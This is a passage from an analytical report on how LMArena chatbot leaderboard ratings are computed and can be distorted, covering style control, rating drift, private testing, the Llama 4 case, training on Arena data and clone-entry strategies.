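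*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated 2,000 battles among seven models of known strength. The fitted ratings recovered the true order when any two models could be paired, but placed only the top three correctly when some pairings were ruled out.

The critics warn that Arena's own network could break up in this way, but they don't show that it has. The network was dense in the period that Chen and colleagues studied, when voters had compared 2,231 of the 5,565 possible pairs among 106 fixed models. Arena also keeps using battles against models that it no longer lists, which preserves links that would otherwise disappear. The more realistic danger is that estimates of how distant generations of models compare depend mostly on a few old comparisons.

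In its reply to the critique, Arena disputed several other findings but not the count of retired models. It promised to be clearer about how it retires models and to "explicitly mark which models are retired". It has partly kept this promise. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a public list has recorded models retired from battles since June 15, 2025. Arena kept that commitment in its April 2026 policy and its current one, and the changelog refers readers to GitHub for updates. None of these pages mentions marking retired models on the leaderboard itself.

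Arena hasn't adopted the auditable rule its critics proposed, which was to retire the weakest 30% of proprietary, open-weight and fully open models separately, so that no group lost more than its share. The critics also complained that the rule at the time was ambiguous. It allowed Arena to retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer models in its series, or cheaper and better rivals, were available. The current policy is looser, because Arena reserves the right to retire models and gives newer versions and cheaper, better rivals only as examples of reasons.

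### Can a 1,500 in 2026 be compared with a 1,300 in 2024?

If both ratings come from the same current leaderboard, the 200-point gap predicts that the newer model would win 76% of battles between them. If the 1,300 comes from a copy of the leaderboard saved in 2024, the gap may mean very little.

Part of the difference could come from the arbitrary constant in the ratings. LMSYS gave the June version of GPT-4 a rating of 1,153 in December 2023, while Chen and colleagues set the same version to 1,000 for their analysis. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French site compar:IA, sets the average of all models to zero. If a leaderboard reset the average to zero after every update, an unchanged model's rating would fall whenever stronger models joined.

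Fixing one older model's rating, as Arena did with Mixtral 8x7B, prevents that kind of drift. But it makes every other rating depend on how well that model does. If new votes made Mixtral look 10 points weaker against all the others, their ratings would rise by 10 points while Mixtral's stayed the same.

Arena has also changed which votes it counts and how it turns them into ratings:

| Date | Change |
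|---|---|
| December 2023 | Bradley-Terry replaces the Elo system |
| August 2024 | Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, becomes available |
| July 2025 | A stronger filter for repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes; an improved weighting scheme balances rare and common pairs |
| By August 2025 | Style control is the default on at least some leaderboards |
| October 2025 | Arena narrows its definition of coding prompts and applies it to old votes |
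| January 2026 | Arena applies its vote filters more consistently |
| May 2026 | Votes from converted chat sessions begin to count, including some from earlier months |

LMSYS (2024) introduced style control as a separate ranking. Arena's changelog begins in July 2025 and does not record when style control became the default. On August 26, 2025, Arena returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style seemed to affect search differently, which implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. A rating from before the change in default measures something different from one after it, even for the same model and votes.

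When Arena changes its filters or its formula, it can recalculate old models' ratings along with new ones. Ratings on one day's leaderboard therefore share a method, but a rating quoted in an old press release isn't updated. Arena reported minimal changes in rank after the January 2026 revision, with larger shifts possible for models that had few votes.

Looking up the older model's rating on today's leaderboard avoids the problems with the constant and the method. It doesn't make the 76% prediction reliable, because the two models may never have been compared directly, and voters judged them on different prompts with different standards. Voters would still very probably prefer the newer model, because a 200-point gap is several times larger than most of the errors measured so far.

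The best check is to put the older model back into battles, as LMSYS did with GPT-4. Chen and colleagues recommend permanently keeping a set of unchanged models in battles as a reference. They tested the idea on 18 models. For each model, they used votes on the others to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that change. With this correction, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

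## How much do style and length affect the votes?

People can see an answer's length, headings and bold text before they read it. If appearance alone wins votes, a model's rating partly reflects its developer's layout choices. Arena tries to remove this effect with style control, which adds length and formatting as variables in the rating model so that it compares language models as if their answers looked alike.

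### The extra terms in the regression

Style control began with LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which set out to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and the Claude models so low. The ordinary fit has one column per model. LMSYS added four more columns, for an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. Each new column holds the relative difference between the two answers in a battle:

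z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

where f is the length or the count. An answer of 500 tokens against one of 520 gives −0.02, while 20 tokens against 40 gives −0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then rescaled each column so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the difference typically varies across battles. The log-odds that A beats B become

ln(p_AB / p_BA) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

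and the fit finds the strengths β and the style coefficients γ together.

Because each model has its own column in the regression, the coefficients for style and length have to be estimated from differences between battles. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same proportion, the votes between them couldn't separate the effect of A's length from A's strength. But if A wins 60% of the battles in which its answer is longer and 50% of the others, the fit will give length a positive coefficient. It then also applies that coefficient to A's usual length and subtracts the result from A's rating.

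For length, LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249. Since e to that power is 1.28, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other has 28% higher odds of winning, which raises an even chance to 56%. On the rating scale this is 173.7 × 0.249, or 43 points. If a model's answers are usually that much longer than its opponents', style control would lower its rating by roughly that amount, and a raw lead of 50 points would shrink to about 7. By comparison, only 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena's text leaderboard on November 22, 2026.

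After this adjustment, a gap in ratings predicts the win rate for two answers of equal length and formatting. Predicting how people would vote on the answers the models actually write requires adding the style terms back in.

Adding these terms changed several ranks in 2024, when models could still share a rank:

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
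| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell and the Claude models rose, as LMSYS had suspected. LMSYS wrote in its summary that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but the full adjustment did not change its position on the overall leaderboard. The coefficient for length was eight times as large as the coefficient for any kind of formatting, yet Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the adjustment for formatting than from the one for length. The effect on a rating depends on both the coefficient and how unusual the model's habits are, and Opus presumably used much less formatting than its rivals but was not much briefer.

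Arena now publishes rankings with and without style control for text, search, documents and image input. The main text leaderboard appears to be style-controlled, since the raw ratings have a separate page. LMArena found that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable in votes from spring and summer 2025.

### What 137,293 French votes add

*What Wins a Vote?*, the most detailed study of presentation, uses votes from compar:IA, the French government's site. It covers 116 models and 137,293 votes in which people chose a winner. It measures five kinds of formatting, answer length, and properties of the language such as sentence length, counting only the text on screen when the person voted.

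The study reports how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival:

| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
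| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Odds that are 19% higher turn an even contest into a win rate of 54.3%, worth about 30 rating points. With length and language in the model, bold text is worth about 18 points. (The last column uses the 127,092 battles that had every measurement. On those same battles, the formatting-only figure for bold is 20.4%, so the drop isn't due to the missing ones.)

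Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words. It hardly depends on an answer's total length, and it has a stronger association with winning than bold text does. Subject matter could explain part of this association, because answers full of specific names and technical terms also repeat themselves less. The association falls to 13.3% when capitalized words are left out, as a rough way to exclude names, and to 11.7% when common function words are left out, so it doesn't depend on either group alone.

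Bold text matters more than length in the French study, whereas LMSYS found that length had by far the largest effect and bold text the smallest. The two studies differ in their voters, languages, models and units. LMSYS used relative differences, while the French study used plain ones, in which an extra 200 tokens count the same whether the other answer has 100 or 2,000. The sizes of the coefficients therefore can't be compared directly.

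Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. With the full set of features, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten or more ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Yet the extra features barely improved predictions of individual votes. The statistical model predicted the winner in 63.5% of battles with formatting alone and in 64.2% with the full set. Because so many language models have similar ratings, an adjustment that explains little about any one vote can still change their ranks a lot.

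The association with bold text was much weaker in longer conversations. In the formatting-only model, it was 30.1% when people voted after one prompt and 7.4% when they voted after several. With length and language included, it fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, while the association with vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Bold text may help people find the main points of an answer when they have little else to judge by, and matter less once they have seen how a language model handles follow-up questions. The study treats this explanation as a hypothesis because voters decide for themselves whether to continue, and those who do may differ in other ways.

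### Why the features can't be separated

Longer answers tend to have more lists and more bold text. If every answer with bold text also had a list, the votes would determine only the combined effect of the two, and the fit could divide it between them in any proportion. Real answers vary enough to give a definite estimate for each feature, but that estimate depends heavily on which other features are in the model. In the French data, the figure for lists falls from 16.8% to 1.7% as other features are added. In LMSYS's data, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the model included only formatting and 0.031 when it also included length.

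So it makes little sense to ask how many points a list is worth. The combined adjustment is steadier than its parts, but it has a more serious problem that would remain even if every feature varied independently. Presentation may sway voters regardless of content, or better answers may tend to be longer and more clearly organized, and the adjustment doesn't separate these two explanations. LMSYS illustrated the second with step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer to a hard question both longer and better.

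Suppose two models, A and B, give answers that are either complete or partial. Only the complete answers have headings, because they have several parts. A writes a complete answer 80% of the time and B 40% of the time. Voters ignore the headings. They choose a complete answer over a partial one in 80% of cases, and are evenly split when both answers are complete or both are partial.

| Which answer has headings | Share of battles | A's win rate |
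|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 48% | 80% |
| Both or neither | 44% | 50% |
| Only B's | 8% | 20% |

A wins 62% of all battles, which gives it a lead of 85 points, and that lead comes entirely from better answers. When the fit includes a column for headings, the best fit has a strength gap of zero and a headings coefficient of ln 4, or 1.39, because these values reproduce all three rows exactly. Style control therefore rates the two models as equal and removes the lead A earned.

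Now imagine that every answer from both models is equally complete. A just uses headings more often, in 80% of its answers against 40% for B, and voters prefer answers with headings. The table and the fit would be the same as before, but now removing the 85 points would be right. More votes wouldn't distinguish the two cases, but stripping the headings from both models' answers before people voted would, because A would still win 62% of battles in the first case and only 50% in the second.

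Some of the French results suggest that voters favor certain formatting and longer answers partly because these make answers more useful. Code blocks go with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding prompts but 6.1% lower odds on writing prompts, as one would expect if voters reward formatting where it is useful. The sorting of prompts into tasks was rough, however, and nobody has validated it on these votes. Length goes with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This pattern fits well with the idea that extra length helps until an answer is complete, though voters who simply like long answers might produce it too.

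Loading time is a less obvious case. Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data, runs a rival leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that answers that took longer to load won more often. Scale AI suspects that people take the delay as a sign of careful thought, but a slower model may really have reasoned more before answering. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh. In direct comparisons, extended thinking helped Claude models on hard prompts but made little difference on easy ones, so the adjustment may well have removed a real advantage on the hard prompts.

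### What happens when only the presentation changes?

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only one aspect of an answer. In an early example, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

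This is direct evidence that a fluent, full-length answer can beat a more accurate one. It is weaker evidence about Arena, because Wu and Aji's judges were comparing answers to questions they hadn't asked. Arena's voters write their own prompts and know better what they need, although someone who asks a factual question often can't check the answer. Being too short is also a flaw, so the result would be more worrying if the brief answers had contained everything the reader wanted.

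It is hard to change one feature of a response without changing others. Telling a model to be brief can also make it seem less knowledgeable, the side effect that gives *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) its title. Markup is easier to isolate because a site can show the same words with or without bold text and headings. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and formatting. In 2026, *What Wins a Vote?* still called on leaderboards to run such an experiment.

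### Do voters reward a friendly tone?

Tone is another part of presentation that a count of headers misses. For LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The win rates seem to show a strong taste for cheerfulness:

| Tone of the answer | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive |
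|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 78% | 64% | 55% |
| Positive | 71% | 59% | – |
| Neutral | 64% | – | 41% |
| Very negative | 65% | 54% | 40% |

Very negative answers beat negative ones. Arena attributes this to prompts like "Roast me", where users want the chatbot to be rude. Neutral answers get weak results, which Arena interprets as a general preference for emotional expression.

But these win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers. If the better models of early 2025 were also more cheerful, cheerful answers would win more often even if voters didn't care about tone. The regression does account for this, and its coefficients for tone are small, ranging from −0.043 for a negative tone to 0.029 for a very positive one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji made almost no difference, at −0.004, although they had a small positive association with winning in the French votes.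 When LMArena controlled for formatting, length, tone and emoji together, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 (discussed in the next section) fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Tone is also hard to separate from other qualities. LMArena's example of a negative answer is a reply to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The reply tells the user that they didn't need to mention Sally's sex, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when the answer is one. A voter may have rejected this reply because it was wrong rather than because of its tone.

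*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) isolates the effect of tone more closely by rewriting advice on moral questions to sound more receptive to other points of view, without changing its conclusion. Readers rated the rewritten versions of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. For text by language models, the gain was 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.24. The models' original answers were already far more receptive than the human ones, which probably left less room for improvement.

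The smaller figure is the relevant one for Arena, where models compete only with each other. It suggests that a typical model now gains little from a warmer tone, though even a small preference could decide some votes between nearly equal models. The experiment used ratings of advice, and people may judge coding answers differently.

Flattery goes beyond tone when a model agrees with something it should have disputed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers from Arena's votes and two other collections of human preferences for how far they validated the user, taking into account whether the user's claim was sound. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. This is weaker support for the idea that voters reward flattery than a simple count of agreeable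 answers would give. (Even a modest preference of this kind may be a hazard, which a later section takes up.)

Votes can't show whether a pleasant answer was also more useful. The design of *Mind the Style* (2026) could, because it compares a friendly chatbot with a direct one on the same map-navigation task and measures both how satisfied people are and whether they succeed.

### Which ranking should readers see first?

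Arena, Scale AI and compar:IA all adjust for style by default on at least some of their leaderboards. Scale AI does so because it wants to measure preferences over "core model capabilities". In its raw votes, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won only 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, from first place to fourth.

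Formatting can also depend on how a leaderboard connects to a model. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently format their answers when its software called them, and it chose not to prompt them for formatting. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth. That handicap would matter little to someone using o3 through an app that asks for formatted answers, so the adjustment makes the ranking more useful in this case.

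Another argument for adjusting rankings is that it mostly removes developers' incentive to pad their answers. But an adjustment only protects against the features it includes. LMArena said in 2025 that it would soon extend its control for tone to all categories, but the leaderboard history that Arena has since released distinguishes only between rankings with and without style control. A strong adjustment for length could also discourage developers from giving complete answers, for the reason shown in the example of A and B.

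*What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side and stating plainly that the adjustment may remove some quality along with any bias. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its position depends on presentation. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable because they already expected GPT-5.3 to do well. However, the study found no clear evidence that adjusted rankings agree better with capability benchmarks, which a later section examines.

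The case for showing both rankings is stronger, because we can't tell from the votes which one is right. Arena already publishes both for its text leaderboard, but few readers will look for a second page, and developers will quote whichever rank is higher in their press releases. Putting the two ranks in adjacent columns would take almost no work. Readers who don't plan to tell a model what length and layout to use should give more weight to the raw rank, since it includes everything voters responded to. The adjusted rank is more relevant to those who do.

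## Can a developer raise its rank without building a better model?

Developers quote their Arena ranks when they launch models, so they have reason to aim at the rank itself. They choose which version of a model to enter, how many versions to test beforehand and which one to release. The Bradley-Terry fit does not adjust for those choices.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 family of language models. In its announcement, Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". The rating was enough for second place, but people could only download a different version. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers soon noticed the difference and found that Meta had labeled the tested version as optimized for conversation.

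Arena then tested the downloadable version. By April 12 it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many of the ratings in between were close, so the 30-place drop makes the difference look larger than it was. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoji. Style control lowered that version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting probably explain only part of its advantage.

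Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters, and promised to update its policies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). To have a score listed before release, a developer must now confirm in writing to Arena that the tested and released models are identical. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later conceded that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

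The new rule closes this loophole, but a developer can still tune a model to Arena's voters and then release it. If Meta had released the experimental version, it could have kept second place without breaking any rule.

### Picking the luckiest score

The other controversy that spring was over private testing, in which developers enter unreleased versions in battles under code names. A developer can test many versions and release only the one that scored best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that this inflates ratings even if the versions are equally good.

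If N equally good versions each receive n votes, their measured ratings will differ by chance, and the highest will exceed the true rating by about

gain ≈ c_N × 347 / √n

where 347/√n is the standard error from before, and c_N is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. With 50 versions, c_N is 2.25.

| Versions tested | c_N | Gain at 1,000 votes each | Gain at 3,000 votes each |
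|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The gain grows slowly with the number of versions. Going from 50 to 100 versions, with 3,000 votes each, would add less than 2 points. But small gains can change a model's rank at the top of the leaderboard. On November 22, 2026, an extra 14 points would have moved Claude Opus 5.5 from fifth place to second.

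In its reply to the critics, Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, using a simulation that started from real Arena data. This is close to the 14 points in the table. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena battles and estimated that testing 27 versions and reporting the best would gain 45 points. But the models in that sample had a median of only 163 battles each. At 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch, the same estimate implies a gain of about 10 points.

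The critics' paper reports much larger simulated gains, but they are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Luck alone can't produce either gain at 3,000 votes. For the best of 20 versions to stand out by 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times what chance would produce. The rest of the spread would have to come from real differences between the versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, correctly makes the same objection.

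But the note also assumes that every model has at least 3,000 votes. Arena's rule at the time was to announce scores after 2,000 votes, including votes cast before release, and the minimum is now 1,000. The gain from luck could therefore be nearly twice what Arena's reply suggests.

The critics also tried the strategy on Arena itself. In March 2025, they entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena they were the same. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the result was statistical noise.

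Both sides are right about this experiment. Each rating had a margin of roughly 21 points, so the gap between them had a margin of about 30, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a developer who picks the better score exploits this noise. With margins that wide, the higher score of two identical copies would be about 6 points too high on average.

### Do fresh votes remove the gain?

Luck in private testing doesn't carry over to new votes. If Arena discarded all votes cast before release, the chosen version's expected gain would disappear at once, however many versions the developer had tried. If Arena combines old and new votes, the gain shrinks gradually. A 14-point gain from 3,000 private votes would still be about 8.5 points after 2,000 new votes, and about 1.4 points after 27,000.

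In 2025, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The current policy applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release. It treats the score as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes", but doesn't specify how many that is or whether votes from the private testing still count afterward.

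The timing also matters commercially because a developer announces its rank at launch, when luck affects the rank most, and few people will check a month later whether it has slipped.

### When the versions really differ

The versions developers test usually come from different training runs or settings, and some are better than others.

Suppose the true ratings of the versions have a standard deviation of τ, and each measured rating has a standard error of σ. The best measured score will exceed the average version's true rating by about c_N√(τ² + σ²). Of that advantage, a share of

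τ² / (τ² + σ²)

is a real improvement, and the rest is luck. With 27 versions, τ = 20 and 3,000 votes each, the best score will be about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points are real and only 4 are luck, so fresh votes would barely lower the rating.

Arena defends private testing by arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable, since users also benefit if developers release the better version. In the critics' second experiment, one version may have been better than the other. The two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which had slightly different strengths, got ratings of 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error, so at least part of it is probably real.

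But "best" means best at winning votes on Arena. If the versions differ mainly in how chatty they are, private testing selects the chattiest. Arena replied that any non-trivial gain must come from substantial improvements to the model. The Llama 4 case suggests otherwise, unless anything voters like counts as an improvement.

Real differences between versions also make unequal access to testing more serious. In the example, a developer that tests 27 versions releases a model about 38 points better, by the voters' standards, than one from an equally skilled developer that has to pick a version without testing, and fresh votes won't close that gap. The critics simulated the same situation with two model families and found that the family with the lower average could finish ahead because its developer tested more versions.

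### Who was allowed to test?

Between January and March 2025, the critics collected about 5,800 battles from Arena and counted the unreleased models in them. Meta had 27, all in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had 43 if models on Arena's leaderboard for image input are included. The critics also point to November 2024, when Google took first place on the 14th, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it with a newer version on the 21st. This suggests that Google was testing several versions at once, but doesn't show how many.

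The critics have an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than they expected. They disclosed this in the paper. Arena didn't dispute the count of 27 in its reply.

Arena denied favoring any developer. It said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large labs submit more models because they build more. It had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, which it said was two to three times as many as it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. But that comparison leaves out Meta and Google, which had the most private models in the critics' count.

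The critics said the policy on private testing was unstated, and Arena replied that it had been public since March 2024. LMSYS did publish a policy on March 1, 2024, but in the same reply Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants. LMArena was open about private testing itself, and its *Two Year Celebration* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. But outsiders couldn't see how many versions a developer had tested to get a given score.

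It is still unclear whether every developer had the same chance to test many versions at once. The critics infer from the counts that only some companies knew they could. But a university lab that trains one model a year would test few versions even if it knew the rule.

The critics wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena has done neither. Its current policy allows multiple versions within the system's capacity, keeps the results private and lets a developer withdraw an unreleased model before testing is complete. (A developer can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun.)

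Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, suggested a milder remedy, a footnote beside each top model listing how many versions the developer had tested and how they scored. Arena had responded that it publishes only the score of the released model. Willison objected that this doesn't address cherry-picking, because the developer chooses which model to release after seeing the scores. The footnote seems better than a cap, which would also prevent some useful testing. It would let readers judge whether a developer had found one lucky version or built a consistently strong family of models.

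### More battles and more data

In the critics' data from early 2025, the most-shown Google and OpenAI models each appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles. The peaks were lower for xAI (22%), Meta (17.9%) and Reka (3.3%). These single-day peaks exaggerate the usual differences. Arena replied that it favors the best models, whoever made them, and that its policy said so.

Extra battles on Arena don't raise a model's expected Bradley-Terry rating, although Willison suggested that a model that stays there longer has more chances to win and rise to the top. The extra battles help a developer mainly by giving it more information about what voters ask and which answers they prefer.

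By counting the battles in which each company's models appeared, the critics estimated how much of Arena's data each company had received:

| Group | Estimated share of data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Arena objected to the critics' figure for open models, which it quoted as 8.8%, and gave its own as 40.9%. The critics' figure covers only fully open-source models, while Arena's also includes open-weight models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download. The critics' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's total.

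So the disagreement is largely about definitions. Arena is right that open models as a whole received a substantial share of the data, but individual companies received very unequal amounts. Google and OpenAI each received about two thirds as much as all 83 open-weight models combined.

The estimated shares may also understate the inequality. A company that hosts its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to that model, whereas a developer whose model someone else hosts may have to rely on public releases or request a sample of up to 20%. Testing more versions brings in more data. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one version and 19.4% with three.

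### Can a developer train toward Arena?

Last month's prompts are useful to a developer because some of them recur. Among 197,217 opening prompts that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena has since strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, but even without exact repeats, a developer could learn which kinds of questions to expect.

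To measure how much Arena data helps, the critics took a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters and trained three versions of it, each for the same number of steps. The share of training examples from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%, and the rest came from Cohere's usual mix. They then tested all three on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B:

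| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, hence the paper's claim of a 112% gain. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't improve. The critics conclude that the training taught the model to do well on Arena without making it better in general.

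Arena replied that the experiment is weak evidence about the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. The objection is serious. Going from 23.5% to 49.9% would be a gain of about 200 points on Arena's scale, and nobody has shown that human voters would give the trained model a gain close to that. ArenaHard's ranking of existing models correlates at 98.6% with Arena's, but a test that ranks ordinary models correctly can still overrate a model trained on material similar to the test's.

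The MMLU result is weak evidence as well. Extra training on conversations mostly changes how a model answers, so it could make a chatbot much more helpful without raising its score on a knowledge test. The model might have learned Arena's quirks, or how to answer difficult questions better. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by entering all three versions in anonymous battles on Arena, then having a different group of people judge them on their own prompts.

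The experiment shows that Arena data is valuable for training, at least for a small model and a similar test, but it doesn't measure how many rating points the data would add.

### Why copies help even when the model is right

A developer can also benefit by publicly releasing several near-identical models. An earlier example showed that a copy of one model can change the gap between two others when the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes poorly. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, proved that copies can help their developer even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, when the number of votes is limited.

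They identify two effects of adding a clone. First, the clone gets its own random set of votes, and so another chance at a lucky rating. They call this the lottery-ticket effect, and it always helps the developer. Second, the clone changes the competition by giving every other model one more opponent. This can help or hurt the developer, but the effect becomes small when there are many models and votes. If a model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard that matters to its developer, the extra chance eventually outweighs any harm.

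If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, there are 14 equal entries, and that developer's chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Each other developer's chance falls to 7%.

Unlike with privately tested versions, the developer doesn't need to hide any scores with clones. Every copy stays on the leaderboard, but people mostly notice the highest-rated one. New votes will bring the copies' ratings together over time, but correcting the ranking may take a great many votes if rivals are only a few points away.

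To see how much clones might help in practice, Hays and colleagues treated the ratings on Arena's largest leaderboards on January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths. They simulated votes with up to five clones of each model, then recorded the rank of the best copy. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. The largest gains, about eight places on average for some models, were on the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes. Gains on the main text leaderboard were much smaller.

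Models at the top gained almost nothing, partly because a model that is already first or second has little room to rise. Models with many close rivals gained the most. So cloning looks more useful for moving from 40th place to 32nd than for taking first place on the main leaderboard. The simulation also gave every pair of models the same number of votes, which Arena doesn't do.

Developers can get extra chances at a lucky rating without entering exact copies of a model. Six of the top ten text models on November 22, 2026 were Claude models, and their ratings were within 6 points of each other. Anthropic released them as real products at different times, so entering them isn't a trick, but the company still had six chances.

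### Making developers rank their own models

Arena can't easily ban clones, because a developer could make tiny changes to a copy and call it a new model. Hays and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require anyone to detect them. Each developer has to submit a ranking of its own models, and no model may then score higher than one its developer placed above it:

corrected rating of a model = the lowest rating among that model and all those its developer ranked above it

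Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model and, before seeing their scores, ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 then scores 1,490 and copy 2 scores 1,505, copy 2's rating drops to 1,490. If the scores are reversed, copy 1 keeps its 1,505. Either way, the developer's best rating is copy 1's, so entering the second copy gives it no advantage.

The researchers prove that, whatever ranking a developer submits, it can gain very little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. Some gain is possible because a clone still changes the competition for everyone else, but it shrinks toward zero as the numbers of models and votes grow. They also prove that if developers rank their models correctly, the rule never increases the largest error in the ratings.

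In the simulations, the average benefit of a clone fell to about zero, though a few models could still gain around two places. The order was also closer to the true one, often by dozens of swaps between neighboring models. It remained closer when the developers' own rankings contained moderate mistakes, but not when the mistakes were very large.

Developers might also rank their models wrongly on purpose. A company might have a strong proprietary model and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could lead the open-weight leaderboard but not the overall one. If the company ranks the two honestly, an unlucky score for the proprietary model will also bring down the open-weight model, so the company has a reason to rank the open-weight model first. Applying the rule separately on each leaderboard removes that incentive, but then two models could appear in one order on the open-weight leaderboard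 and in the opposite order on the overall one.

Under the basic rule, a developer that ranks its models in the wrong order by honest mistake will also distort the leaderboard, even with unlimited votes. Hays and colleagues offer a version that applies the correction only when two models' confidence intervals overlap, so clear evidence from the votes overrides the developer's ranking.

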